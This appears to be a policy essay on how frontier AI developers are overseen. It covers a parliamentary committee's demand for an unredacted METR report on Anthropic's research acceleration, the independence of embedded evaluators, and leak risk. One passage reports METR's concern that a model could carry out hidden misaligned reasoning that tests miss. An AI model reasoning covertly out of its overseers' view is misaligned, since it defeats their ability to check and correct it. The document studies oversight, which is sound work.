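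Three views on whether Anthropic had reached the threshold were public by 6 November. Anthropic wrote in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR thought it plausible that the July models had crossed the early warning line. Cotra, working from the published text, thought the company had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The passages that Anthropic removed would probably help show which view is right.

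### Three letters and a deadline

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already looking at AI. In September its chair, Liam Byrne, had asked the government about its plans for regulation, and Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, replied that he welcomed the committee's planned hearing on trust and AI security.

On 27 November Byrne wrote to Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland. *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the letter gave the company a week to provide the complete report or explain each redaction.

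Anthropic answered on the last day, 4 December, and did neither. White (2026) gave one reason for all the redactions, that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She also wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered the findings serious.

White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, had said much the same on X in November. Most organisations concede less when they refuse a request for documents, and this position leaves the company room to reverse its decision.

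The letter also mentioned an essay that Amodei had published that week, which proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. This proposal is in tension with the refusal, because a legislature cannot set or enforce a speed limit without some way to measure the speed, and Anthropic had just declined to show legislators the best measurements anyone outside the company had made. Anthropic could reply that the measurements should go to a specialist regulator rather than a committee of MPs, but White did not make that argument.

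White closed by praising Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a possible alternative source of information for the British state. But in September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Even if it had, testing shows what a model can do, while METR was studying how quickly the company was producing better ones.

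Byrne (2026) wrote back the same day and asked for a copy "on a confidential basis" by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said this did not rule out showing it to a parliamentary committee in confidence. He also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

White had written in the refusal that the information could accelerate other developers. Byrne's summary added the condition "if disclosed publicly". This reduced White's reason for refusing to an objection to publication, which a confidential copy would address. Anthropic may not accept that reading, but it had not publicly replied by 5 December.

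### What a select committee can compel

Byrne asked Anthropic for the report but did not order the company to hand anything over. Commons select committees have a formal power under the House's standing orders to "send for persons, papers and records". On paper, this power extends to private citizens and companies, and commercial confidentiality is not a legal defence against it.

A committee's requests are difficult to enforce because it cannot punish anyone itself. It can report a refusal to the full House, which can declare the person in contempt, but the House last fined someone in 1666 and last imprisoned someone for contempt in 1880. Dominic Cummings, who had run the main campaign for Brexit, refused to appear before a committee in 2018. The House found him in contempt and formally admonished him in April 2019, and by the end of July he was the Prime Minister's chief adviser. In 2021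 the Commons Committee of Privileges proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, because the existing penalties had so little force.

Most witnesses come anyway, since a public refusal looks bad. In July 2011, Rupert and James Murdoch at first declined to appear on the date a committee had chosen to question them about phone hacking, but they came after it issued a summons. Anthropic sells to British customers and wants a say in British AI law, so it too has reasons to avoid a public fight with Parliament.

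The House of Commons would find it harder to compel a foreign company, because it has no jurisdiction over people or documents in California and an American court would be unlikely to enforce its summons. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, turned down repeated invitations from a Commons committee in 2018, the committee could only warn that it would summon him the next time he entered the country.

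The same committee had more success with documents. In November 2018 it learned that Ted Kramer, the founder of a small American software company that was suing Facebook, was in London on business. He had internal Facebook papers that a Californian court had sealed. An official of the House went to his hotel with an order to produce them, and Kramer handed them over after being warned about fines and imprisonment. The committee published about 250 pages of them in December.

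Anthropic has staff in Britain, so the committee could summon White. She would probably attend, but she may not have the unredacted report, in which case ordering her to produce it would achieve little. METR has its headquarters in Berkeley and is just as hard to reach. If one of its staff came to London with the full text on a laptop, the committee could in principle try what it did with Kramer. That would be drastic treatment of a nonprofit whose work depends on keeping companies' secrets, and it would discourage other developers from giving METR access.

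Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has a statutory right to information, but only from a short list of public bodies. The business committee, by contrast, can demand papers from almost anyone in the country but has little means of making them comply.

Neither committee can force Anthropic to hand over METR's full report. The ISC could instead ask GCHQ for its own assessment of how fast AI research is accelerating, and GCHQ would have to answer unless a minister intervened. Anthropic might also find it easier to share a secret with the ISC, because its members and staff routinely handle sensitive papers. But the Official Secrets Act protects particular kinds of government information, and a company's research data would probably not become an official secret just because the ISC had read it.

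### Why a head start for rivals is also a safety concern

Anthropic's commercial argument for secrecy is easy to follow. If the hidden evidence showed that AI agents are very good at tuning one stage of training but waste computing power on another, a rival could copy the success and avoid the failure, saving months of work that Anthropic had paid for. Even without the technical details, a rival that learned where the gains came from could direct its staff and money there.

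The safety argument starts from the same facts. If AI research is already moving too fast for safety work to keep up, anything that helps other developers accelerate makes the problem worse, and some of them may be less careful than Anthropic. A lead also gives a cautious company room to pause, which it loses if competitors catch up. On this view, a description of how to speed up AI research is dangerous in somewhat the same way as instructions for making a pathogen.

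White's letter does not quite make this argument. It says that the information could accelerate others, and the next paragraph recalls Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", but the letter does not say, perhaps for brevity, that acceleration elsewhere would be dangerous. Still, the commercial reason would justify every redaction on its own, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safety reason made any difference.

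The comparison with a pathogen is also flawed in one respect. A laboratory that withholds instructions for making a pathogen is not usually making the pathogen to sell, but Anthropic uses the knowledge it withholds to speed up its own research, which is the activity it wants the industry to slow. The safety argument therefore depends on acceleration being less dangerous at Anthropic than elsewhere. That may be true, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and checking the claim would require some of the evidence it withholds.

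Secrecy could even make the race worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central conclusions that it observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. If that is right, governments may have little time to act, and they are more likely to act on evidence they can examine. Publishing the evidence might save rivals a few months, but it might also bring forward rules that slow everyone down. Nobody knows which effect would be larger, and the answer probably varies between passages, since a chart of the overall trend is more useful to a government than to an engineer, who would learn more from a training recipe. Giving a single reason for all the cuts hides that variation, which may be why Byrne first asked for an explanation of each cut.

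### Confidential disclosure to a committee

Both arguments depend on the information reaching another developer. MPs do not train AI models, so a copy that stayed with the committee would not speed up any developer's work. To refuse the committee a copy on the same ground, Anthropic has to argue that the copy might leave the committee.

That worry is reasonable. METR's staff handle secrets every day, and they risk a lawsuit and the loss of future access if they reveal too much. MPs have no contract with Anthropic, and no one has vetted them. Leaking a committee's private papers is a contempt of the House, but the penalties are as weak as those for ignoring a summons. Parliamentary privilege also prevents a company from suing an MP who reads its secrets aloud in the chamber. In October 2018 Peter Hain, a member of the House of Lords, used that privilege to name the retailer Philip Green as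 the businessman who had obtained a court order stopping a newspaper from reporting allegations covered by NDAs. The committee might also decide that the public interest required publication, as happened with the Facebook papers.

But the risk of helping rivals depends on how the committee reads the report, and giving it a permanent copy is the riskiest option. In 2017 the government let MPs read, in a supervised room, its analyses of how Brexit would affect British industries. Anthropic could offer the same, or let METR's staff brief the committee in private. It could also lift some redactions, so that MPs saw the evidence about the pace of research but not the methods behind it. If the company refused all of these, helping rivals would seem less likely to be its real concern. It might instead be worried about precedent, since a legislature in Washington or Brussels would ask for the same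 treatment.

Anthropic could fairly object that the request penalises openness. It invited METR in, and a developer that had refused would have had no report for Byrne to request. If committees obtain every confidential review, companies may show reviewers less. The committee could reduce that problem by asking the other leading developers for similar evidence, so that Anthropic was not the only one to face questions.

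The MPs would also need advisers to help them understand what they read. If METR's specialists disagreed after eleven weeks, a committee is unlikely to do better in an afternoon with the same charts. Many people with the right expertise have worked for a developer or hope to. The advisers would still be the first outside readers of the full evidence whom Anthropic had not chosen, and they could tell the committee whether "about twice as fast" was a fair reading of it.

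## Independence when access depends on consent

METR could measure the pace of research at Anthropic because Anthropic gave it access. No law gives reviewers the right to examine a frontier developer, so they can work there only while the company consents. The developer can influence reviewers by granting or renewing access, setting the scope of the review and paying for it. Friendships between reviewers and the developer's staff can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

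### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models pursued their intended goals, including during training. He saw a precedent in the supervisors some regulators station inside banks. Gyges (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, quoted the commitment in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered flatly that METR is not.

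Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October it announced METR's embedded team. According to EconoTimes, the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories defined in advance, but it decides whether a passage falls into one of them.

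Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, since a team that works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's office depends on the company for almost everything it does there. Anthropic presumably means that the organisation behind the team should be able to survive without Anthropic, as METR could.

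Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced another team on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the team, whose work includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

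Apollo Research welcomed the industry's move towards embedding evaluators, but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a developer's decisions. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether anyone acted on an evaluator's findings than to count her staff or read about her access.

### Access that a developer can withhold

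A developer decides whether a review happens, when it starts and how long it lasts. Some outside reviewers have had no access before a model's release, some less than a week, and others more than 20 business days. A developer may keep a review short for innocent reasons, since it has to assign staff to help the reviewers and a long review may delay a launch. But a reviewer with four days can do little more than run the tests she already has, with no time to design new ones for that model or repeat a test that went wrong.

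The prospect of renewal gives the developer influence over a reviewer even if the developer never threatens anything. Suppose a reviewer has written a criticism that is true but not essential to her report. Nobody will miss it if she leaves it out, and keeping it may make next year's negotiation harder. METR's spring 2026 pilot, with its silent exits and omitted criticisms, suggests that such pressures are real, but it does not show that METR changed a conclusion to keep its access. A difference in tone between METR's reports on its partners and those on DeepSeek and Qwen, which it tested without permission, would prove little because METR saw so much less of the Chinese companies.

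A developer's control over access is clearest when it refuses. Even a state body cannot insist on access. Anthropic reportedly declined in September to submit its latest model to the British institute.

Public commitments make it harder for a company to refuse access. Anthropic has announced METR's team by name, so it could not easily send the six people home without anyone noticing. It could still answer their questions more slowly or decline more of their requests. As Anthropic describes it, the accord's pledge is to work with independent evaluators in general, so a company could also replace a difficult reviewer with an easier one without breaking the pledge.

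The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks developers to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ. This would make it harder for a company to hide that it had replaced a critical evaluator. If three teams had worked on the same risk and the company dropped the most critical one, the other two would know. But they would also depend on the company's consent, and might conclude that criticising it could end their own access.

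### Setting the scope

Developers usually choose which models and questions a reviewer examines. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include the largest developers, says that companies arrange outside assessments "where appropriate". In the typical process it describes, the developer's staff assess a model's dangerous capabilities and then the safeguards against them, and the developer may bring in outsiders to confirm or supplement that work.

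The effect of controlling a review's scope is easier to document than the effects of the other forms of control. METR's gpt-oss review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model's weights at all, so it produced no unwelcome answer to that question for the company to suppress.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports have a milder version of the same limit, because Anthropic writes the argument and METR responds to it. A reviewer who starts from someone else's argument is probably better at finding a weak step than a topic the argument leaves out. Still, METR (2025) went beyond the evidence it was given when it reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage. It thought Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing significant "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the company's tests would not reveal. METR considered this unlikely, but the gap in the tests slightly reduced its confidence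 in the report's conclusion. It recommended further tests, better tracking of incidents and filtering of the training data.

Embedding a reviewer at the company could reduce the developer's control over the scope of the review. A reviewer who talks to engineers every day may hear about a problem that the company would not have asked her to examine. Anthropic says one purpose of the arrangement with Accenture is to find "blind spots". But a reviewer who spots a problem may need more data to investigate it, and Anthropic could decline individual requests during METR's autumn assessment.

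### Who pays

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction, so a falling-out with Anthropic could not bankrupt it. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months.

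METR's free use of developers' models is worth money, because companies normally charge customers by the token (a short piece of text). METR needs to run the models it tests, but it also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering. It would otherwise have to pay for those tokens, so they are closer to a donation.

Accenture's position is very different. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better and neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which came out on the same day as the partnership, is that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It is hard to see how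 Accenture meets this condition.

| | METR | Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from Anthropic | None | Direct payment for evaluation |
| Other benefits or business | Free use of models | Largest deployment of Claude Code |
| Staff | About 35 | More than 700,000 |
| Main business | Research on AI risk | Consulting and technology services |

Accenture would not depend on the fees. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would receive about $200 million a year, compared with annual revenue of around $70 billion. The wider business relationship is more worrying, because Accenture helps companies adopt AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe would alarm its own clients as well as Anthropic's.

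The best evidence that such arrangements distort findings comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to commission regular audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment covering 473 factories, they randomly assigned auditors to about half. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. They reported much more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

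AI evaluation is less routine than measuring smoke, and METR and Accenture have more public reputation to lose than a small Indian audit firm. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from payment. That matters for METR because it has solved the payment problem but is still chosen by the company it reviews.

### Personal ties

A developer can hire reviewers and their colleagues, though it has little direct control over whom its employees befriend. The field is small, and a reviewer may one day want a job at the company she is assessing. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a research centre it shares with some of those companies' staff.

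In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same names recurring across the twelve organisations that make up the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding adviser to another evaluator, Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and led the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Bak-Coleman argues that, with a few exceptions, the organisations belong to one network that grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

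These facts show that reviewers have opportunities for bias, but not that anyone softened a finding for a friend, which would be very hard to detect from outside. Shared backgrounds may make reviewers harsher in some cases, since many people in this network believe AI could cause a catastrophe.

Bank supervision, the precedent Amodei chose, provides better evidence. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failings. His 2009 report described supervisors who were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job. Although these supervisors had legal powers and public salaries, working inside a bank and needing its staff's cooperation to get information seem to have changed how some of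 them behaved.

### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published the fullest attack on METR's independence on 16 September, a month before Anthropic announced the embedded team. Gyges argues that METR's staff would probably have to recuse themselves from assessing Anthropic under the standards that apply to accountants, because of their social ties. Gyges also argues that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to oversee a company with thousands of employees and millions of users, and that METR's authority is worthless because Anthropic can revoke it at will.

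Gyges also sees financial ties between METR and Anthropic, even though METR refuses cash. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, used to support the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the money was always likely to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

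The money is the weaker part of this case. Ten million dollars is about a seventh of what METR said it had raised in the six months to August, so METR could probably have managed without it. Donors who hold Anthropic shares may also want to know whether the company is heading for a disaster, but they might prefer to hear about it privately, so the link is worth disclosing.

METR's record is a better answer to the charge of bias. It has found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, judged some of the company's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and disclosed in November that a private risk report expressed less certainty than the public version. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic could have left most of this out. Gyges also accuses METR of failing to correct Amodei's comparison with bank supervision. But METR had publicly said in 2024 that it was not an auditor and did not provide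 meaningful oversight, which undercuts the idea that it wants to be mistaken for a regulator.

In the reviews of October 2025, May 2026 and November 2026, METR criticised parts of Anthropic's reasoning but agreed that the risk was low. That conclusion may well have been correct each time. But the record does not yet show what METR would do, or what Anthropic would allow, if METR concluded that the company should stop using a model.

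The staffing objection is partly right. METR lists 27 technical staff, so evaluation is a larger part of its work than Gyges suggests, and its new funding should let it hire more. Six people can check particular safety claims but cannot follow everything that thousands of employees and a great many AI agents do. But more staff would help less than one might expect as long as developers' willingness to share information is the tighter limit.

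Gyges treats METR's revocable authority as the least of the objections, but it seems the strongest, because METR cannot fix it. Even if METR moved out of the shared office, paid for every token and tripled its staff, Anthropic could still end the arrangement. Publicity gives METR some protection, and so does its freedom to criticise Anthropic using public information after it leaves. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. That would be an improvement, but Anthropic would still have chosen the auditor and its powers.

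Gyges goes too far in claiming that entertainment is the only field that societies mostly leave to regulate itself. American brokers have long had a private regulator, and after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the nuclear industry set up its own body to inspect power plants. But a government agency with legal powers over the companies backs each of these bodies, and AI reviewers in the United States have no comparable backing.

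### Removing overseers whom the law protects

Legal authority may not be enough to make an overseer independent, although the comparison with bank regulators assumes it is. On 24 January 2025, four days after President Trump took office, the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, citing "changing priorities". Most of them oversaw domestic departments, but they included Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, whose remit covered military intelligence agencies.

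By law, the President can remove an inspector general, but he must first give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons specific to that person. He dismissed several inspectors general without doing either, so the requirement did not delay their removal. Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the President had broken the law. She refused to reinstate them because he could give the required notice and remove them again a month later.

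The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy. In January 2014, a majority of the board concluded that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records lacked a valid legal basis. In January 2025, the White House asked the board's three Democratic members to resign and removed them when they refused. That left one member, two short of a quorum.

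Two of the three removed members sued. The statute did not expressly restrict removals, but in May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that theirs were unlawful, reasoning that Congress had meant the board to be independent of the President it advised and monitored. An appeals court suspended his order that summer and later sided with the government.

Legislators who oversee intelligence can also be removed from their posts. In January 2025 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, replaced Mike Turner, a fellow Republican, as chair of the House Intelligence Committee. Turner said Johnson had mentioned concerns from Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, while Johnson denied that Trump had made the decision. Whoever was right, party leaders can replace a committee chair, and those leaders may be allies of the President.

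### Britain's committee and the Cabinet Office

Members of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee have better protection against dismissal. Only their own House of Parliament can vote to remove them, and they choose their own chair. In July 2020 Boris Johnson's government wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair, but the Committee elected Julian Lewis. Johnson's party expelled Lewis from its parliamentary group the same day, but he remained chair, and the Committee published its delayed report on Russia within a week.

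The Committee's weakness is its dependence on the Cabinet Office for staff and money. In 2025 it complained that the intelligence community's budget had grown by about £3 billion since 2013 while its own resources had not kept up. A civil servant who drafts a criticism of the Cabinet Office for the Committee may also need a good reference from the department for her next job. That can influence what she writes even if no one threatens her, in the same way that hoping for renewed access can influence a reviewer's criticism of a developer.

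METR is more financially independent than the ISC, because Anthropic does not set METR's budget or employ its staff. American inspectors general have a related funding problem. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that coordinates their work, and later released some of the money.

### Weaknesses that belong to consent

Familiarity, limited resources and gaps in scope therefore affect both kinds of oversight, and a statute reduces these problems only if it addresses them specifically. A law can protect an overseer's job but not her budget, as in Britain. The American law on inspectors general set out a procedure for removing them but gave them little remedy when the President ignored the procedure.

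Reviewers depend on the organisation under review mainly when their access rests on its consent. The CIA cannot dismiss a senator from the intelligence committee or choose a friendlier committee. Its inspector general is more exposed, because the President, who appoints the agency's director, can also remove the inspector general. Anthropic is in a stronger position than either the agency or the President, because it can choose its reviewer, set her terms and end her access without having to notify a legislature or give reasons.

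An oversight body created by law can also outlast the removal of its members. When the President removed the inspectors general, their offices, staff and legal duties remained, and deputies took over as acting heads. The privacy board could not function as a board, but the law establishing it still existed and anyone could see the empty seats. If a developer ends a review, by contrast, there may be no office left to fill, and outsiders may not know the review has stopped unless the developer had announced it or the contract lets the reviewer tell them.

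The courts also offer a reviewer less recourse. Judge Reyes could compare the President's emails with a public statute and declare that he had broken it. A reviewer who loses her access has only her contract to rely on. If it lets the developer end the arrangement at any time, she cannot claim a breach, even if everyone involved knows that the developer was reacting to her last report.

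## Leak risk: vetting, penalties and what a leaker stands to lose

A developer's power to end a reviewer's access also discourages leaks. A small nonprofit may fear losing access more than a lawsuit, because it could never pay the damages anyway. Governments rely much more on vetting and the threat of prison.

### Four ways a secret gets out

Carelessness is probably the most common cause of leaks. An overseer mentions a classified programme in a taxi, or a reviewer types the name of an unreleased model into a shared calendar. Governments make such slips harder by having people read classified material in guarded rooms without phones, on computers with no internet connection. A reviewer usually works on ordinary cloud services, so prevention depends more on her habits. Under either system, a slip in conversation may go unnoticed. Losing defence information through gross negligence is a crime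 in the United States, but prosecutions are rare, and a careless official is more likely to lose her clearance. A developer could sue a careless reviewer, though it would often do better to encourage her to report the mistake quickly.

Hackers can steal secrets from people who have done nothing wrong. Isolated networks help, but governments cannot isolate everything. Vetting itself creates more secrets to steal. In a breach discovered in 2015, hackers took background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. A developer that shares data with a nonprofit reviewer gives hackers a second target, usually one with a smaller security team. Hacking is a crime whether the stolen secret is commercial or classified, but the threat of prison does little to deter hackers in countries that will not extradite them.

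Security vetting is best suited to preventing the sale of secrets to a competitor or a foreign state. Investigators look for debts, foreign ties and anything that could expose a person to blackmail. The two legal bases are also most similar for this kind of leak, because selling a trade secret, like selling classified information, can bring a long prison sentence, and the FBI investigates both offences. But a developer has to decide whether to call the FBI, and may hesitate if a trial would publicise its poor security.

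Vetting is much worse at predicting who will leak on principle. A loyal employee may pass every check and then learn something she thinks the public must know. Once the secret is in a newspaper, investigators know there has been a leak and only have to find the source. Classification law punishes her whatever her motive, while American trade-secret law mostly leaves it to the developer to sue her.

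### Expected penalties

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker proposed treating crime as a choice under risk. In the simplest version of his model, the expected penalty equals the chance of being caught and punished multiplied by the size of the sanction. A person who reasons this way leaks only if the result matters more to her than the expected penalty.

The table applies the model to a small nonprofit thinking of publishing a secret and to an official thinking of giving one to a newspaper. All the numbers are invented. The nonprofit has $10 million and would not give up its access to developers' models for less than $40 million.

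| Sanction | Chance | Size | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official: prison | 30% | 8 years | 2.4 years |
| Nonprofit: damages a court might award | 50% | $100 million | $50 million |
| Nonprofit: damages it could actually pay | 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| Nonprofit: lost access after a leak | 80% | $40 million | $32 million |
| Nonprofit: lost access after a harsh but permitted report | 15% | $40 million | $6 million |

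The official's sentence does not depend on her wealth, but the nonprofit can lose no more than it has, so a larger claim would not deter it further. Even if the developer sued for $1 billion, the expected payment would still be $5 million. METR is richer than this hypothetical nonprofit, with around $71 million in recent commitments, but a frontier developer could probably claim far more than that for a stolen training method.

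Losing access is a much larger threat in this example. It is also more likely, because a developer needs proof to win in court but can cut off access on suspicion alone. Other developers may then refuse to work with the nonprofit too. The $5 million and the $32 million should not be added together, since a bankrupt nonprofit has no use for access.

The last row shows why the threat of losing access also weakens independence. A developer can end access over an unwelcome report as well as a leak, whereas a court will not award damages for a report that the contract allows, and an official cannot go to prison for lawful criticism. With these numbers, the nonprofit expects to lose more from a harsh but permitted report than it would have to pay in damages for an unlawful leak.

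The model doesn't fit careless leaks, which nobody chooses to make, and it may not fit leaks made on principle, because the leaker may think the public benefit justifies going to prison. Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Reviewers who leak are easier to identify than most officials who do, because fewer people have seen the same material. If six embedded evaluators and a few dozen employees have seen a chart, the developer has a short list of suspects.

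### Leaks of state secrets

Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained classified workstations for an intelligence unit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he got a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and began posting secrets on the chat platform Discord around January 2022. He ran hundreds of searches unrelated to his job. His superiors twice warned him to stop taking notes on intelligence and making "deep dives" into it, but he kept his access until his arrest in April 2023.

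Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts of retaining and transmitting defence information. Each count carried up to ten years in prison, and in November 2024 he was sentenced to 15 years in total. Prosecutors said he wanted to impress friends online. It is hard to believe he thought this was worth even a small chance of 15 years in prison, so he probably either did not expect to be caught or did not think about the risk. By December 2023, the Air Force had disciplined 15 people, after its inspector general found that some of them had deliberately failed to report what they knew about him. Vetting and monitoring had produced warnings, but the people who received them did not cut off his access.

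A government with millions of cleared people will probably always have a few like him. *Tackling the Security Clearance Backlog* (Aftergood, 2018) reported that just over 4 million people were cleared at the end of the 2016 fiscal year, down from 5.1 million three years earlier. *Security Clearance Guide 2026* (Jones) cites a later official count of 3.7 million for 2023, including about 1.26 million with Top Secret clearances. If one cleared person in a million leaked each year (another invented number), the United States would have about four leakers annually.

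The government also has poor data on its own vetting. In December 2025 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that more than 60% of the vetting data it reviewed from seven agencies were unreliable. Much of the problem was in data on how long vetting took, so this is weak evidence about whether vetting identifies likely leakers. But agencies that cannot reliably measure how long vetting takes probably do not know how well it works.

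Unlike Teixeira, James Wolfe worked in oversight, and his is the best-known recent case from that side. He had been director of security for the Senate Intelligence Committee for more than 28 years and looked after the classified material that agencies sent it. The FBI was investigating how classified information had got into a news article, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Senate Employee Sentenced to Prison Term on False Statements Charge*. When agents asked Wolfe in December 2017 about his contacts with reporters, he lied.

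Prosecutors never charged Wolfe with leaking classified information. He admitted lying to the FBI about whether he had given reporters non-public information. That information was unclassified and concerned a witness the committee had summoned. Prosecutors asked for two years in prison, according to Courthouse News' *Senator Staffer Gets 2 Months for Lying to FBI*, but in December 2018 the judge gave him two months and a $7,500 fine.

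Investigators in the Wolfe case secretly obtained years of one reporter's phone and email records, which no developer could do on its own, but they still did not get a conviction for the leak they were investigating. A committee employee who leaks can therefore expect a lighter punishment than the threatened ten years in prison, although Wolfe also lost his career.

Members of Congress have immunity for what they say in the chamber, so losing access can be the main penalty for leaking, as it is for reviewers. Senator Patrick Leahy gave up his seat on the intelligence committee in 1987 after letting a reporter read an unclassified draft report on the Iran-Contra affair, though the agencies whose secrets he had read could not have removed him.

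### Leaks from developers and their reviewers

There seems to be no public case of an outside safety reviewer selling a developer's secrets or publishing them in breach of an NDA. This is only weak evidence that reviewers are reliable. Even if each of METR's roughly 35 staff were a hundred times more likely to leak than the cleared officials in the invented example above, METR would average one leak in about 290 years. A developer might also settle a leak without disclosing it.

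The closest thing to a disclosure on principle came from Nathan Labenz, a volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022. In his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls concluding that OpenAI did not have the model under control. OpenAI would not discuss its safety plans with him. He told a few friends in AI safety research what he thought of the unreleased model, and on their advice he spoke to an OpenAI board member, who had seen a demonstration of the model but had never used it. Another tester told OpenAI about Labenz's conversations, and the company removed Labenz from the project for talking to outsiders.

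Labenz considered going to the press or to Congress but did neither. He wrote about a year later that he had kept quiet partly to avoid popularising criminal uses of the model, and partly because he worried about damaging his relationship with OpenAI. He ran a company that used OpenAI's models, so he still had something to lose after his removal. He mentions no lawsuit, and OpenAI may not have needed one to keep him quiet.

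In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with dangerous hacking abilities, and restricted it to selected organisations. A small group in a private online forum gained access the same day. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) relays reports that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether the contractor was assessing safety or doing some other kind of testing. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that its own systems were affected.

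The leak had other causes besides the contractor. The group found the model partly by guessing its location from information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, a company that helps developers train AI. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that Anthropic had earlier left details of the model in a publicly accessible database. It also quotes a security executive, David Lindner, who thought a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the selected companies probably had access.

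In February 2023, Meta shared its LLaMA model with outside researchers it had approved, and the full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The case shows how little an approval process protects a file that many people can copy, although these researchers were not reviewing Meta.

Most of the other known cases involve developers' own staff. In 2025 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that he took information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI training. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information.

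Aschenbrenner denies leaking anything sensitive. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says he shared a document on safety and security with outside researchers after removing sensitive material, and that this was normal at the company. OpenAI reportedly objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also says OpenAI told him that a memo he wrote about its security was a major reason for his dismissal.

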